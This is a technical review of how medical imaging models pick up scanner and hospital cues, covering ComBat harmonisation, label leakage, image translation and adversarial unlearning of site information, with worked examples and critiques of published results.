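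Inferred labels tend to fail on unusual images. In *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, the tool labelled all 120 chest images correctly but gave the wrong view for 7 of 182 knee images, and five of the seven were taken with a horizontal beam. A network that infers labels can also learn a shortcut. Selby and colleagues trained one to identify the frontal view, and its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained text.

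For MRI, the header offers many settings to group by. A name such as "T1-weighted" is too coarse, because different combinations of settings can produce that look. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) turns the settings into discrete categories and groups scans that share them. It then trains a network to place each scan close to a written description of its settings and to other scans in its group, including those from different patients. A scan that lands far from its description may have a faulty header. However, the similarity between real scans and their descriptions varied a good deal, averaging 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a low value is a reason to check the header but doesn't prove an error.

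Grouping by pixels alone is riskier, because the groups may separate sick patients from healthy ones instead of one scanner from another. Making features match across such groups would remove the disease. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, reduce this risk by asking an expert to pick a few examples of each value *s* of the suspected cue, spread evenly over diseased and healthy patients. They average the features of the N examples,

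μ_s = (1/N) Σ Φ(X_i)

and give every other image the value whose average points in the direction closest to that image's features. Since each average contains disease in the same proportion, disease should have little influence on the choice.

They applied this to medical devices in chest radiographs and rulers in photographs of skin. For collapsed lungs, weighting the training images by the inferred groups raised a simple classifier's accuracy in its worst group from 35.6% to 71.0%. For skin cancer, accuracy in the worst group rose from 0% to 58.6%, but average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 74.8%.

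These comparisons are with a classifier trained without cue labels, and a ruler is much easier to see than a scanner's noise pattern, so they don't show whether inferred scanner groups can work better than recorded ones. To test that directly, researchers would need images with reliable scanner records. They would train the same classifier once with the recorded groups and once with the inferred ones, then test both versions on images from a scanner not used in training.

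## Can site differences be removed from the data before training?

If the site or scanner is reliably labelled, a developer can estimate its effect on the data and remove it before training. *Harmonisation* means adjusting images, or measurements taken from them, to make them comparable across sites. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where laboratories measured the activity of thousands of genes in small batches and the results differed slightly between batches. Earlier corrections needed batches of more than 25 samples, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, and most studies had far fewer. Brain researchers later adopted ComBat, treating sites as batches and replacing gene activity with measurements such as the thickness of the cortex in each region.

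### How ComBat works

Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, write the model for person *i*, site *s* and measurement *f* as

Y_isf = α_f + X_i β_f + γ_sf + δ_sf ε_isf

Here α_f is the overall average, X_i holds facts about the person such as age and sex, and β_f is the effect of those facts. The site shifts every value by γ_sf and multiplies the ordinary variation between people, ε_isf, by δ_sf.

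ComBat first estimates the shift for each measurement separately. At a site with only ten people, chance can easily distort that estimate, so ComBat pools information across measurements. If a scanner inflates thickness in most brain regions, it probably inflates it in this one too. The method therefore moves each estimate towards the site's average shift:

γ* = (n τ² γ̂ + σ² γ̄) / (n τ² + σ²)

In this formula, *n* is the number of people at the site, γ̂ is the first estimate, γ̄ is the site's average over all measurements, τ² is the variance of the shifts between measurements, and σ² is the variance between people. If γ̂ is 0.6, γ̄ is 0.2, τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 1, the pooled estimate is 0.31 with ten people and 0.56 with 200. ComBat treats δ in a similar way.

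The corrected value, in the form used by Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, is

Y* = (Y − α − Xβ − γ*) / δ* + α + Xβ

ComBat subtracts the part of a reading that age and sex predict, corrects the rest for the site's shift and scale, and adds the predicted part back. For instance, if people of a certain age and sex have an average thickness of 2.50 mm, and the site has a shift of 0.10 mm and a scale of 1.5, a reading of 2.75 mm becomes (2.75 − 2.50 − 0.10)/1.5 + 2.50 = 2.60 mm. This preserves the effects of the covariates in *X*. Otherwise, ComBat would treat the thinner cortices at a site with older patients as an effect of the scanner.

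### One measurement at two sites

ComBat can treat the diagnosis as a protected covariate or not, and either choice can cause problems. Suppose a disease thins the cortex by 0.20 mm and site B's scanner reads 0.10 mm too high. Each site has 100 people and a scale factor of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses exact averages and no pooling. The second and third rows show what ComBat does when the diagnosis is not protected.

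| Average thickness (mm) | A, healthy | A, diseased | B, healthy | B, diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2.50 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Corrected, 50 diseased at each site | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Corrected, 90 diseased at A and 10 at B | 2.63 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.27 |

With equal prevalence, the site averages are 2.40 and 2.50. They differ by exactly the scanner's 0.10 mm, and the correction works perfectly.

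With 90 diseased people at A and 10 at B, the site averages are 2.32 and 2.58 mm. The disease accounts for 0.16 mm of the 0.26 mm difference, but ComBat removes the whole difference. After the correction, a diseased person at A measures almost the same as a healthy person at B. Across both sites, the average gap between healthy and diseased people was 0.28 mm before the correction, which was too large because it included part of the scanner difference. Afterwards it is 0.07 mm, about a third of the true effect. If all the diseased people had been at A and all the healthy ones at B, the correction would have removed the gap entirely.

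Protecting the diagnosis avoids this. ComBat then estimates the effect of disease by comparing people within each site, which gives 0.20 mm, and attributes only 0.10 mm to the scanner. But those comparisons depend heavily on the ten healthy people at A and the ten diseased people at B. Suppose the disease has no effect and the scanners are identical, but by chance the ten at A have cortices 0.05 mm thicker than everyone else and the ten at B have cortices 0.05 mm thinner. ComBat preserves this 0.05 mm difference as an effect of disease, so after correction all 100 diseased people differ from all 100 healthy people by 0.05 mm on average. A later test would overstate the evidence for a disease effect, because it would count all 200 people even though the difference came from only 20 of them.

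Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, calculated the size of the problem. A site with n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy people contributes 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) to the effective sample size. In the example this is 9 per site, or 18 in total. Someone who ignores the sites and compares all 100 diseased people with all 100 healthy people uses an effective sample size of 50 instead. The true standard error is then √(50/18) = 1.67 times the one they calculate, and a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 24%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions doesn't help, because both effective sample sizes grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

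The effect can be large. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic copy, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After they applied ComBat, set to preserve treatment differences, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they instead included batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. In another experiment, whose groups were spread more evenly across batches, the counts were 1,003 and 377.

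*Simulating ComBat* found an average of 109,097 false positives in simulated genetic data from 48 samples with an unbalanced design. Even in balanced designs, the p-values averaged 0.41 instead of the expected 0.5. Brain studies usually test far fewer measurements, so they would have fewer false positives in total, but the same error can affect each test.

Nygaard and colleagues recommend spreading the groups evenly across batches or, failing that, including the batch in the final analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* proposes repairing the two-step procedure with an addition called ComBat+Cor, and tests it on simulations of a bladder cancer study. In that study, 20 of the 57 samples came from batches with only cancers or only controls, so they increased the nominal sample size without increasing the effective one. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*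 (2025) proposes another remedy, which matches people across sites on their recorded traits before applying ComBat. If the sites' populations overlap too little, the method reports that no conclusion is possible.

### When the correction has seen the answers

Harmonisation is harder when the data will train a classifier, because the classifier must be tested as if the patients' diagnoses were unknown. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test set enters the training or the preparation of the data. Many studies allowed this by harmonising all their scans together before splitting them into training and test sets.

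Marzi and colleagues measured how leakage affects harmonisation, using brain scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. Among children scanned at 11 sites, a classifier could identify the site from cortical thickness with 45% accuracy. When the team harmonised all the scans together, accuracy fell to 9%, the same as guessing, but leakage from the test scans made the harmonisation look more thorough than it was. When they estimated the correction from the training scans alone and then applied it to the test scans, accuracy was 13%. Across four age groups and two kinds of measurement, this second procedure removed site differences completely in only one of eight cases.

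Leakage mattered less for predicting age, where it lowered the average error by at most 0.2 years, from 7.55 to 7.35. It has a larger effect when sites are small. In simulations with 36 sites of 25 people each, the error was 7.3 years with leakage and 8.1 on fresh data, but with 250 people per site the two were almost equal. Marzi and colleagues released software that always estimates the correction from the training data.

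Leakage of the labels is harder to avoid. If ComBat protects the diagnosis, it needs each test patient's diagnosis to correct that patient's measurements. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) compares ComBat with protection, ComBat without it, and its own remedy, PrettYharmonize, on data selected so that the label depended strongly on the site. The table gives AUCs for three tasks: predicting sex from brain scans, dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain scans, and death in hospital from the blood tests of patients with sepsis. The first row, which is not from the paper, applies the formula for the AUC from recognising the site alone to the paper's patient counts.

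| Method | Sex | Dementia or impairment | Death from sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site alone | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| No harmonisation | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| ComBat, label not protected | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| ComBat, label protected (uses test labels) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

As in the hand-worked example, unprotected ComBat (third row) removed much of the information the classifiers needed. In a fourth task, predicting age from collections that each covered a different age range, it raised the average error from 6.2 to 15.9 years, and the model guessed the average age for everyone.

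PrettYharmonize avoids using the test labels by trying each possible label. It corrects a patient's measurements once as if the patient were healthy and once as if diseased. One model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the predictions. On simulated data in which only the site was linked to the label, this lowered accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%; guessing gives 50%.

The first row of the table gives reason to doubt the method's results on real data, which Nieto and colleagues consider encouraging. The test patients came from the same sites as the training patients, with the same link between site and label, so a method could predict better by using information about the site. PrettYharmonize uses each patient's site to make its corrections. For dementia and sepsis, predicting from the site alone would have scored higher than any method. For age, guessing the average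 age of each collection would have given an error of roughly 3.5 years, compared with 4.1 for PrettYharmonize.

When the researchers selected patients so that the label no longer depended on the site, PrettYharmonize scored 0.71 for both dementia and sepsis. This was no better than using the data without harmonisation, and no version of ComBat helped noticeably. The selected patients were different people, which may explain part of the drop. A test that reversed the link between site and label would show more clearly whether the method relies on the site.

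ComBat also has no estimate of γ or δ for a hospital that supplied no training data. As Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues (2021) note in *ImUnity*, such methods need adjusting every time a new site joins. The new hospital could supply a batch of images, but their diagnoses would be unknown, and if disease were more common there than at the other hospitals, the estimated shift would again include some of the disease's effect on the images.

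Whether harmonisation is worthwhile depends on the measurement. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods* studied people scanned on several machines and found harmonisation highly advisable for diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water in tissue. It found harmonisation optional, and sometimes best avoided, for structural scans made with uniform settings on one manufacturer's machines.

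### Correcting the images themselves

Neural networks usually take whole images, so developers also try to harmonise the pixels. The simplest methods adjust brightness. One subtracts the image's mean brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the standard deviation of the image's brightness. Another, histogram matching, adjusts brightness so that the image has the same share of dark, medium and bright pixels as a reference image.

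*Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* tested histogram matching on the 41-site collection of Parkinson's and healthy brain scans. A network identified the site of 85% of the test scans both before and after matching. Histogram matching changes the overall distribution of brightness but can't correct local differences, such as those caused by an uneven magnetic field or the coil around the patient's head.

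The team then removed brightness altogether. They warped each brain to fit a standard one and kept only a map of how much each point had to expand or shrink. A network still identified the site from these maps 54% of the time. As a check, they divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

The 54% doesn't measure the scanner's influence alone, because the sites had recruited different people, and both age and disease change the shape of a brain. The network identified the right site from the shape maps for 74% of healthy people but only 32% of patients with Parkinson's. The warping may also produce characteristic errors in images from some scanners. The study did not test whether a disease classifier uses any of these cues.

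For tissue slides, the counterpart is *stain normalisation*. Each of the two dyes absorbs red, green and blue light in its own proportions, so software can estimate how much of each dye lies at every point. It then redraws the slide in the colours of a reference slide. *Colour augmentation* instead changes the colours at random during training, so that colour becomes a less reliable clue to the laboratory. Howard and colleagues could still identify the institution that submitted a slide after using such methods.

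Generative networks redraw an image as if another scanner had made it. ImUnity does this for MRI. In training, it receives two slices from different heights of the same brain scan, the second with its brightness curve randomly altered. It learns to redraw the first slice with the altered contrast of the second. Applying the same alteration directly to the first slice gives the correct answer, so training doesn't require people who were scanned on two scanners. Another component discourages the network from retaining information about the site. To translate a patient's scan, the user supplies the scan and a slice from the reference scanner that sets the contrast.

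Cackowski and colleagues trained ImUnity on 545 scans from 11 sites, then tested it on adults whom two other projects had scanned on several machines. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between a person's scan and the one from the reference scanner rose from 0.845 to 0.919 in one project and from 0.853 to 0.907 in the other. ImUnity needs plenty of training data, since a version trained on only 81 scans lowered the first project's similarity from 0.845 to 0.827.

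Within the 11 training sites, a classifier using texture and shape measurements identified the site with an accuracy of 0.70 before translation and 0.38 after. Guessing would give only 0.09, so some site information remained, although Cackowski and colleagues describe the site bias as removed. Translation also improved the classification of autism. But the network had a component for preserving known traits, which the team had trained with the patients' diagnoses. They apparently did not retrain it for each division into training and test patients, so some of the improvement may come from the same label leakage that affects ComBat.

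Most generative methods can translate only between two particular scanners, according to the review *Machine Learning for Brain MRI Data Harmonisation*, and those trained without paired scans may lose details specific to the individual. Moyer and colleagues' method can handle several sites. One network converts the scan into a scanner-independent encoding, and a second rebuilds the scan from that encoding and a site label. Because the label already identifies the scanner, the encoding doesn't need to contain that information, and a penalty during training discourages it from doing so. After training, the user replaces the label with the reference scanner's. The rebuilt image can't contain more information about the original scanner than the encoding did.

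### The worst scanner

Suppose one scanner shows small tumours clearly and another blurs them. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, argue that features made independent of the scanner can be no more useful than the poorest scanner allows. They express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another and is zero if the two are independent. If Ŷ is the network's prediction, their bound is

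I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ min over s of I(Y; X | S = s)

A prediction computed from features can't contain more information about the disease than the features do. On the blurred scanner, the features can't contain more than the blurred image does. If the features behave the same way on every scanner, they are no more informative on the sharp one. Adding one very noisy scanner to the training data could therefore reduce a fully invariant classifier's performance on every scanner to the level possible on the noisy one.

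Moyer and Golland state the bound for features that are independent of the site, in data where disease is equally common at every site, but their proof requires the features to be independent of the site within each diagnosis. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and one hospital's scanner shows the disease perfectly while the other's produces only noise. A network could diagnose every patient correctly on the first scanner and guess "ill" or "healthy" with equal probability on the second. It would flag half the patients at each hospital, so its output would be independent of the site, yet it would be right for 75% of patients overall. As stated, the bound would limit this network to chance. The bound does hold under independence within each diagnosis, because sensitivity and specificity must then be the same on both scanners, so the network would have to guess on the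 good scanner too.

Even then, the bound limits only what the features reveal about *Y*. If every scanner shows the heart's outline well enough, discarding the extra detail from the best machine won't make an enlarged heart harder to detect, though it could make tiny lung nodules much harder to detect. The reply is weaker for a foundation model, because developers will reuse its features for tasks they haven't yet chosen, and some of those tasks may need the lost detail.

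Moyer and Golland do not advise against such methods, but they expect the best results from features that are only partly invariant. They also note that the bound does not apply to augmentation, which makes the site harder to learn without requiring the features to be independent of it. Translating every scan to the style of the sharpest machine does not avoid the limit, because a generator can't recover a tumour that the original scanner failed to record. Any detail it adds comes from what it learned about other patients.

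## Can a network be trained to discard scanner and site?

Whereas harmonisation changes the data before training, *adversarial unlearning* changes the training so that the network learns features from which a second network cannot predict the site or scanner. Developers need site labels for the training images. The finished network needs none for a new patient, so it can run at a hospital that supplied no training data, where ComBat would have no estimate of the shift.

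During training, the network has three parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image into features, the *task head* turns the features into a diagnosis, and the *site head* uses the same features to predict the site. The site head is the adversary, because the extractor is trained to make the site harder to predict.

### Reversing the gradient

Write L_task for the error in the diagnosis and L_site for the error in the site prediction. The extractor and task head minimise

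L = L_task − λ L_site

while the site head minimises L_site. Because of the minus sign, a worse site prediction lowers the extractor's loss, and λ sets how much this counts.

Training moves each number in a network against its *gradient*, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. In 2015 Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the *gradient reversal layer*, which lets one update serve both aims. The layer sits between the extractor and the site head, passes the features forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −λ as it passes back to the extractor.

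For example, if one feature of a scan from scanner A has the value 1.1, the site head multiplies it by a weight of 2 and converts the result into a 90% probability that the scan came from scanner A.

1. Suppose the task gradient for this feature is −0.3, so raising the feature would improve the diagnosis.
2. The site gradient is −(1 − 0.9) × 2 = −0.2, so raising the feature would also make the scanner easier to recognise. The site head uses its own ordinary gradient to increase its weight, and gets better at recognising scanner A.
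3. The reversal layer multiplies −0.2 by −λ. If λ is 0.5, the extractor receives −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 and still raises the feature, but by a third less. If λ is 2, it receives −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 and lowers the feature, although this makes the diagnosis worse.

A feature that reveals only the scanner has no task gradient to oppose the reversed one, so training tends to remove it.

Before the site head has learned anything, its gradients are useless, so developers often increase λ gradually. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses a schedule from Ganin's later work, λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where *p* is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

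Medical researchers soon adopted adversarial training. Müller and Berens cite 2017 work by Konstantinos Kamnitsas and colleagues, who used it to outline brain lesions. In 2019, *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images* applied it to tissue slides, whose appearance varies between laboratories and within one laboratory over time. Reversal layers are still in use: *Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge* (2025), an entry in a contest to recognise dividing cells, uses one with scanner labels.

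### Alternating updates with a confusion loss

Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, replaced the reversal layer with a scheme that other researchers had used to remove bias from facial recognition. They first train the task and site heads, without any unlearning, until the task error stops falling. Each batch of scans then brings three updates:

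1. The extractor and task head reduce the task error. The error is an average within each scanner, so the largest collection doesn't dominate.
2. The site head alone learns to predict the scanner, while the extractor stays fixed.
3. The extractor alone reduces the *confusion loss*, while the site head stays fixed.

For *N* scanners, if the site head gives scanner *n* the probability p_n, the confusion loss for one scan is

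L_conf = −(1/N) Σ log p_n

It is lowest when every probability is 1/N, which is what a site head should output if the features contain no information about the scanner and each scanner appeared equally often in its training data.

A calculation for two scanners shows why the confusion loss is steadier than reversal. Let *p* be the probability the site head gives the correct scanner. Reversal with λ = 1 pushes down the score behind this probability with strength 1 − *p*, while the confusion loss pushes it down with strength *p* − ½.

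| Probability of the correct scanner | Push from reversal | Push from confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.49 |

Gradient reversal changes the features most when the site head is already confidently wrong, and hardly at all when the scanner is obvious. It also keeps lowering the probability that the site head gives the correct scanner after that probability reaches 50%. The site head can then learn the opposite rule, and the two parts of the network may keep adjusting to each other without settling. The confusion loss has the most effect when the scanner is obvious, stops at 50%, and raises the probability again if it falls further.

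Dinsdale and colleagues saw reversal fail in this way. When they trained a version of their network with a reversal layer on two datasets, its site head identified the correct dataset only 7.2% of the time. Swapping its answers would have made them right 92.8% of the time, so the features still revealed the scanner. The alternating scheme raised the training time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds but does not slow prediction.

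### Brain age on three scanners

In the main experiment, a network predicted people's ages from brain MRI scans. The scans came from UK Biobank (5,508 for training), OASIS (813) and the Whitehall II study (452), which each used a different Siemens scanner. The table gives the average error in years on new people and how often a site head correctly identified the scanner from the final features. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

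| Training | Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall | Scanner named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Task error averaged within each scanner | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| The same, with unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning removed nearly all the scanner information that the site head could use, with little or no loss of accuracy in the age predictions. But most of the improvement over ordinary training on OASIS and Whitehall came from the different averaging. Unlearning itself reduced the errors by 0.17, 0 and 0.06 years.

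Unlearning had a larger effect on one scanner that was left out of training. With training on OASIS and Whitehall only, the error on Biobank was 5.71 years after ordinary training, 4.56 with the different averaging and 3.38 with unlearning. The last figure is surprisingly close to the 3.25 years of a network trained on Biobank's own scans. The other two combinations showed much less benefit. Compared with the different averaging alone, unlearning reduced the error on OASIS from 4.19 to 4.07 when OASIS was left out, and raised the error on Whitehall from 4.56 to 4.60 when Whitehall was left out.

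Unlearning also helped more when data were scarce. With only 452 scans from each collection, it reduced the age errors from 5.31, 5.80 and 3.50 years to 4.11, 4.10 and 3.11. The team then applied it to ABIDE, which has 27 to 165 training scans from each of 16 sites. The site head's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.42%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The age error fell at every site except one, whose participants were much older than those at the other sites.

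### When the ages barely overlapped

People in the three main collections had broadly similar ages. To make the task harder, Dinsdale and colleagues selected training scans from Biobank and OASIS so that the two age ranges overlapped by only 15, 10 or 5 years. The test scans still covered all ages. One version of the network unlearned the scanner from all the training scans, and another unlearned it only from scans of people in the overlapping age range, while still learning to predict age from everyone. The table gives the errors in years for Biobank and then OASIS.

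| Shared ages | Ordinary training | Unlearning on all scans | Unlearning on shared ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 6.11 / 4.44 | 5.49 / 4.37 |
| 10 years | 9.66 / 13.6 | 4.20 / 4.29 | 3.93 / 4.04 |
| 15 years | 8.91 / 10.4 | 3.82 / 4.39 | 3.75 / 3.99 |

Ordinary training did very badly, probably because recognising the scanner was an easy way to narrow down a person's age. The site head identified the scanner 100% of the time after ordinary training, 56% to 58% after unlearning on all scans, and 50% to 53% after unlearning on the shared ages.

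Unlearning on all scans worked better than expected from the theory of invariance. In the training data, age and scanner were so closely linked that features independent of the scanner would have lost much of their information about age. Yet the network predicted age to within about four to six years. Its features can't have been independent of the scanner in the training data, since age alone would usually have identified the scanner. The figures of 56% to 58% come from test scans, where the link was much weaker. Unlearning on all scans may have worked this well because the unlearning was incomplete.

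A second experiment shows how unlearning can conflict with the task. The team selected people so that 80% of those under 65 were women and 80% of those over 65 were men, then tried to remove both sex and scanner from the features. When they used all the scans to unlearn sex, training became unstable after about five passes through the data. The errors were 5.25 and 5.62 years, compared with 3.45 and 4.85 after ordinary training, and the site head still identified the scanner every time. When they unlearned sex on a subset with the same mix of men and women at every age, the errors were 3.53 and 4.53 years, and the site head's accuracy fell to 52%. Balancing made almost no difference when sex was linked to the scanner instead of to age, presumably because the network could then discard both without losing much information about age.

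If the age ranges did not overlap at all, Dinsdale and colleagues suggest adding a further set of scans from each machine, made with the same protocol. These scans would not need labels for the main task, because unlearning uses only the scanner labels.

### Outlining brain tissue

The team also trained a network to outline grey matter, white matter and fluid in scans from Biobank and OASIS. They used a U-Net, which compresses the image to a narrow *bottleneck* and then expands it. *Skip connections* carry detail directly from the early layers to the late ones. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

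| Training on both collections | Biobank | OASIS | Scanner named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.906 | 0.915 | 100% |
| Unlearning at the last layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Unlearning at the bottleneck | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Unlearning at both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

Unlearning at the bottleneck alone reduced accuracy and left the scanner fully identifiable at the last layer, because the skip connections and later layers could restore that information. Cackowski and colleagues apply a confusion loss at the bottleneck of their image translator, ImUnity, which they built without skip connections for this reason.

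Unlearning made little difference to the outlines when both collections had labels. It helped considerably when few or none of the OASIS scans had labels, because unlearning could still use the unlabelled scans. A program produced the reference outlines. If that program outlines tissue differently on the two scanners, a high Dice score means that the network has reproduced the difference.

### Weak and unstable adversaries

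The extractor only has to stop one particular site head from identifying the scanner. Suppose the features include two numbers that have the same sign in every scan from scanner A and opposite signs in every scan from scanner B, with each combination of signs equally common. A site head that can only add up weighted features will end up assigning a probability of 50% to every scan, so the extractor has nothing left to correct. But the sign of the two numbers' product would still identify the scanner every time.

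Müller and Berens found such leftover information in networks they had trained with a reversal layer. In their training data, the disease was linked to a second attribute, and 95% of the images fit that link. They predicted the attribute for each test image from the 30 images with the most similar features. For patient sex in chest radiographs, accuracy was 85% after ordinary training and 69% after training with the reversal layer, compared with 50% for guessing. For an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans, the accuracies were 84% and 76%, respectively.

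A site head is a stronger adversary if it has more layers or is updated several times for each update of the extractor. The final check for scanner information also needs a strong classifier. Dinsdale and colleagues tested their unlearned networks by further training the site head used during unlearning, but they trained a new one to test ordinary networks. A new site head, or one with a different design, might have identified the scanner in the unlearned networks with more than 34% accuracy.

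Results can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026), adding a reversal layer raised the standard deviation of the external AUC across three runs from 0.02 to 0.10. Dinsdale's team made training steadier by including at least one scan from every scanner in each batch.

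### Keeping the disease in the features

An adversary can remove signs of disease even when it works as intended. The invented cancer hospital has tumours in 400 of its 1,000 images, and the community hospital has them in 100 of its 1,000. If the features detected tumours perfectly and contained nothing about the machines, a site head could still guess "cancer hospital" for every image with a tumour and "community hospital" for every other image. It would be right for 400 + 900 = 1,300 of the 2,000 images, or 65%. The extractor can bring this down to 50% only by making tumours harder to detect.

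One solution is to unlearn on a balanced subset, for instance 100 images with tumours and 600 without from each hospital. The presence of a tumour then doesn't help predict the hospital, and the task head can still learn from all 2,000 images. This is the same idea as unlearning only on shared ages.

Another is to give the site head the diagnosis along with the features. The extractor is then trained to make its features independent of site within each diagnosis, which suits hospitals with different disease rates. Developers must also give the hospitals equal weight within each diagnosis. Otherwise, the site head would output 80% for the cancer hospital whenever it received the diagnosis "tumour", and the confusion loss would keep changing the features even though they had not caused that output. On Kaur and colleagues' toy images, independence within each type of toy worked better than overall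 independence.

A third is to train a separate site head for each diagnosis. Each head can learn how scanners affect images with that diagnosis, but it has fewer images to learn from. In the invented example, the site head for tumours would have only 500 images, 100 of them from the community hospital. For a rare disease, the site head could easily be too weak to find the scanner information.

These methods need the diagnosis only during training, whereas ComBat needs it for each new patient if it is to protect the effect of disease. If some training images have no diagnosis, a conditional adversary can use the task head's predictions instead. CDAN, a well-known method for ordinary pictures, does this, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that a smoothing technique made CDAN more accurate and, in some cases, much steadier. In medical images, the predictions may rely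 on the scanner, and the adversary would then compare the wrong groups of patients.

Dinsdale and colleagues suggest using only scans of healthy people to train a network to discard scanner information when nearly all the patients with a disease were scanned on one machine. This assumes that the scanner affects images of healthy and diseased brains in the same way. They did not test the idea on a disease.

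Rebalancing the training images, by drawing rare combinations of the disease and a second attribute more often, can work better than training with an adversary. Müller and Berens tested their networks on images in which they had reversed the link between the two attributes.

| Training | AUC, fluid around the lungs (linked to sex) | AUC, retinal deposits (linked to noise pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
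| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.92 |

For the radiographs, rebalancing alone did best, and adding the adversary made the results worse. Without rebalancing, the adversary also did worse on the radiographs once more than 90% of the images followed the link. For the retina scans, the three remedies gave similar results. The noise pattern is more like a scanner's effect than sex is, because the researchers added it to the images afterwards and it is unrelated to anatomy. Sex affects chest anatomy, so discarding it may harm the network's performance more.

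### Unlearning on foundation-model features

In pathology, many developers now start from a foundation model and train only a small classifier on its features. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 such models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that technical differences between centres affected all of them. Correcting the features after the model had produced them reduced the diagnostic errors these differences caused but did not eliminate them.

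*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small adapter network on its features, with a reversal layer connecting the adapter to a site head. The paper reports that hospitals became much harder to predict, while disease classification was as good or better, including on data from outside the training domain.

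*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) gives results for 11 networks whose task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer in slides from four hospitals. The results for four of these networks are below.

| Model | Hospital AUC, before → after | Cancer-type accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.95 → 0.58 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Virchow | 0.91 → 0.49 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
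| MUSK | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

These figures probably overstate how much hospital information the adapter removed. An earlier version, *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification* (Zhang and Luber, 2025), reports a hospital AUC of 0.5000 for MUSK after unlearning, with no variation between the five test rounds. A site head gets exactly this score if it gives the same answer for every image, so this one had evidently stopped working. A new head trained on the same features might still have identified the hospital, but the 2025 papers don't describe training one.

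The cancer task was also unusually easy. The researchers sampled 500 small patches from each of 80 slides and kept only the roughly one-tenth that another foundation model had classified correctly and with confidence. An adapter could lose subtle signs of disease without affecting accuracy on such clear examples.

A small model can also unlearn site while it learns to imitate larger models. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to recognise the 40 sites that supplied a set of breast cancer slides, then froze it. They then trained a small model to reproduce the features of three foundation models, while a reversal layer pushed the small model's features away from those of the frozen site network.

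They compared eight small models with and without this step on three other breast cancer collections. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. For the largest model, it rose from 0.862 to 0.893, from 0.909 to 0.918 and from 0.470 to 0.494 on the three collections. AUC changed less and sometimes fell. The consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size, because two of the test sets had fewer than 40 slides.

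It is less clear whether the gains came from removing site information, because the paper does not measure how well the small models' features still predict the site. As the paper describes the method, the reversal also acts on a small connecting network between the model and the site network. The connecting network could satisfy the loss by flipping the sign of its output, without changing the model's features.

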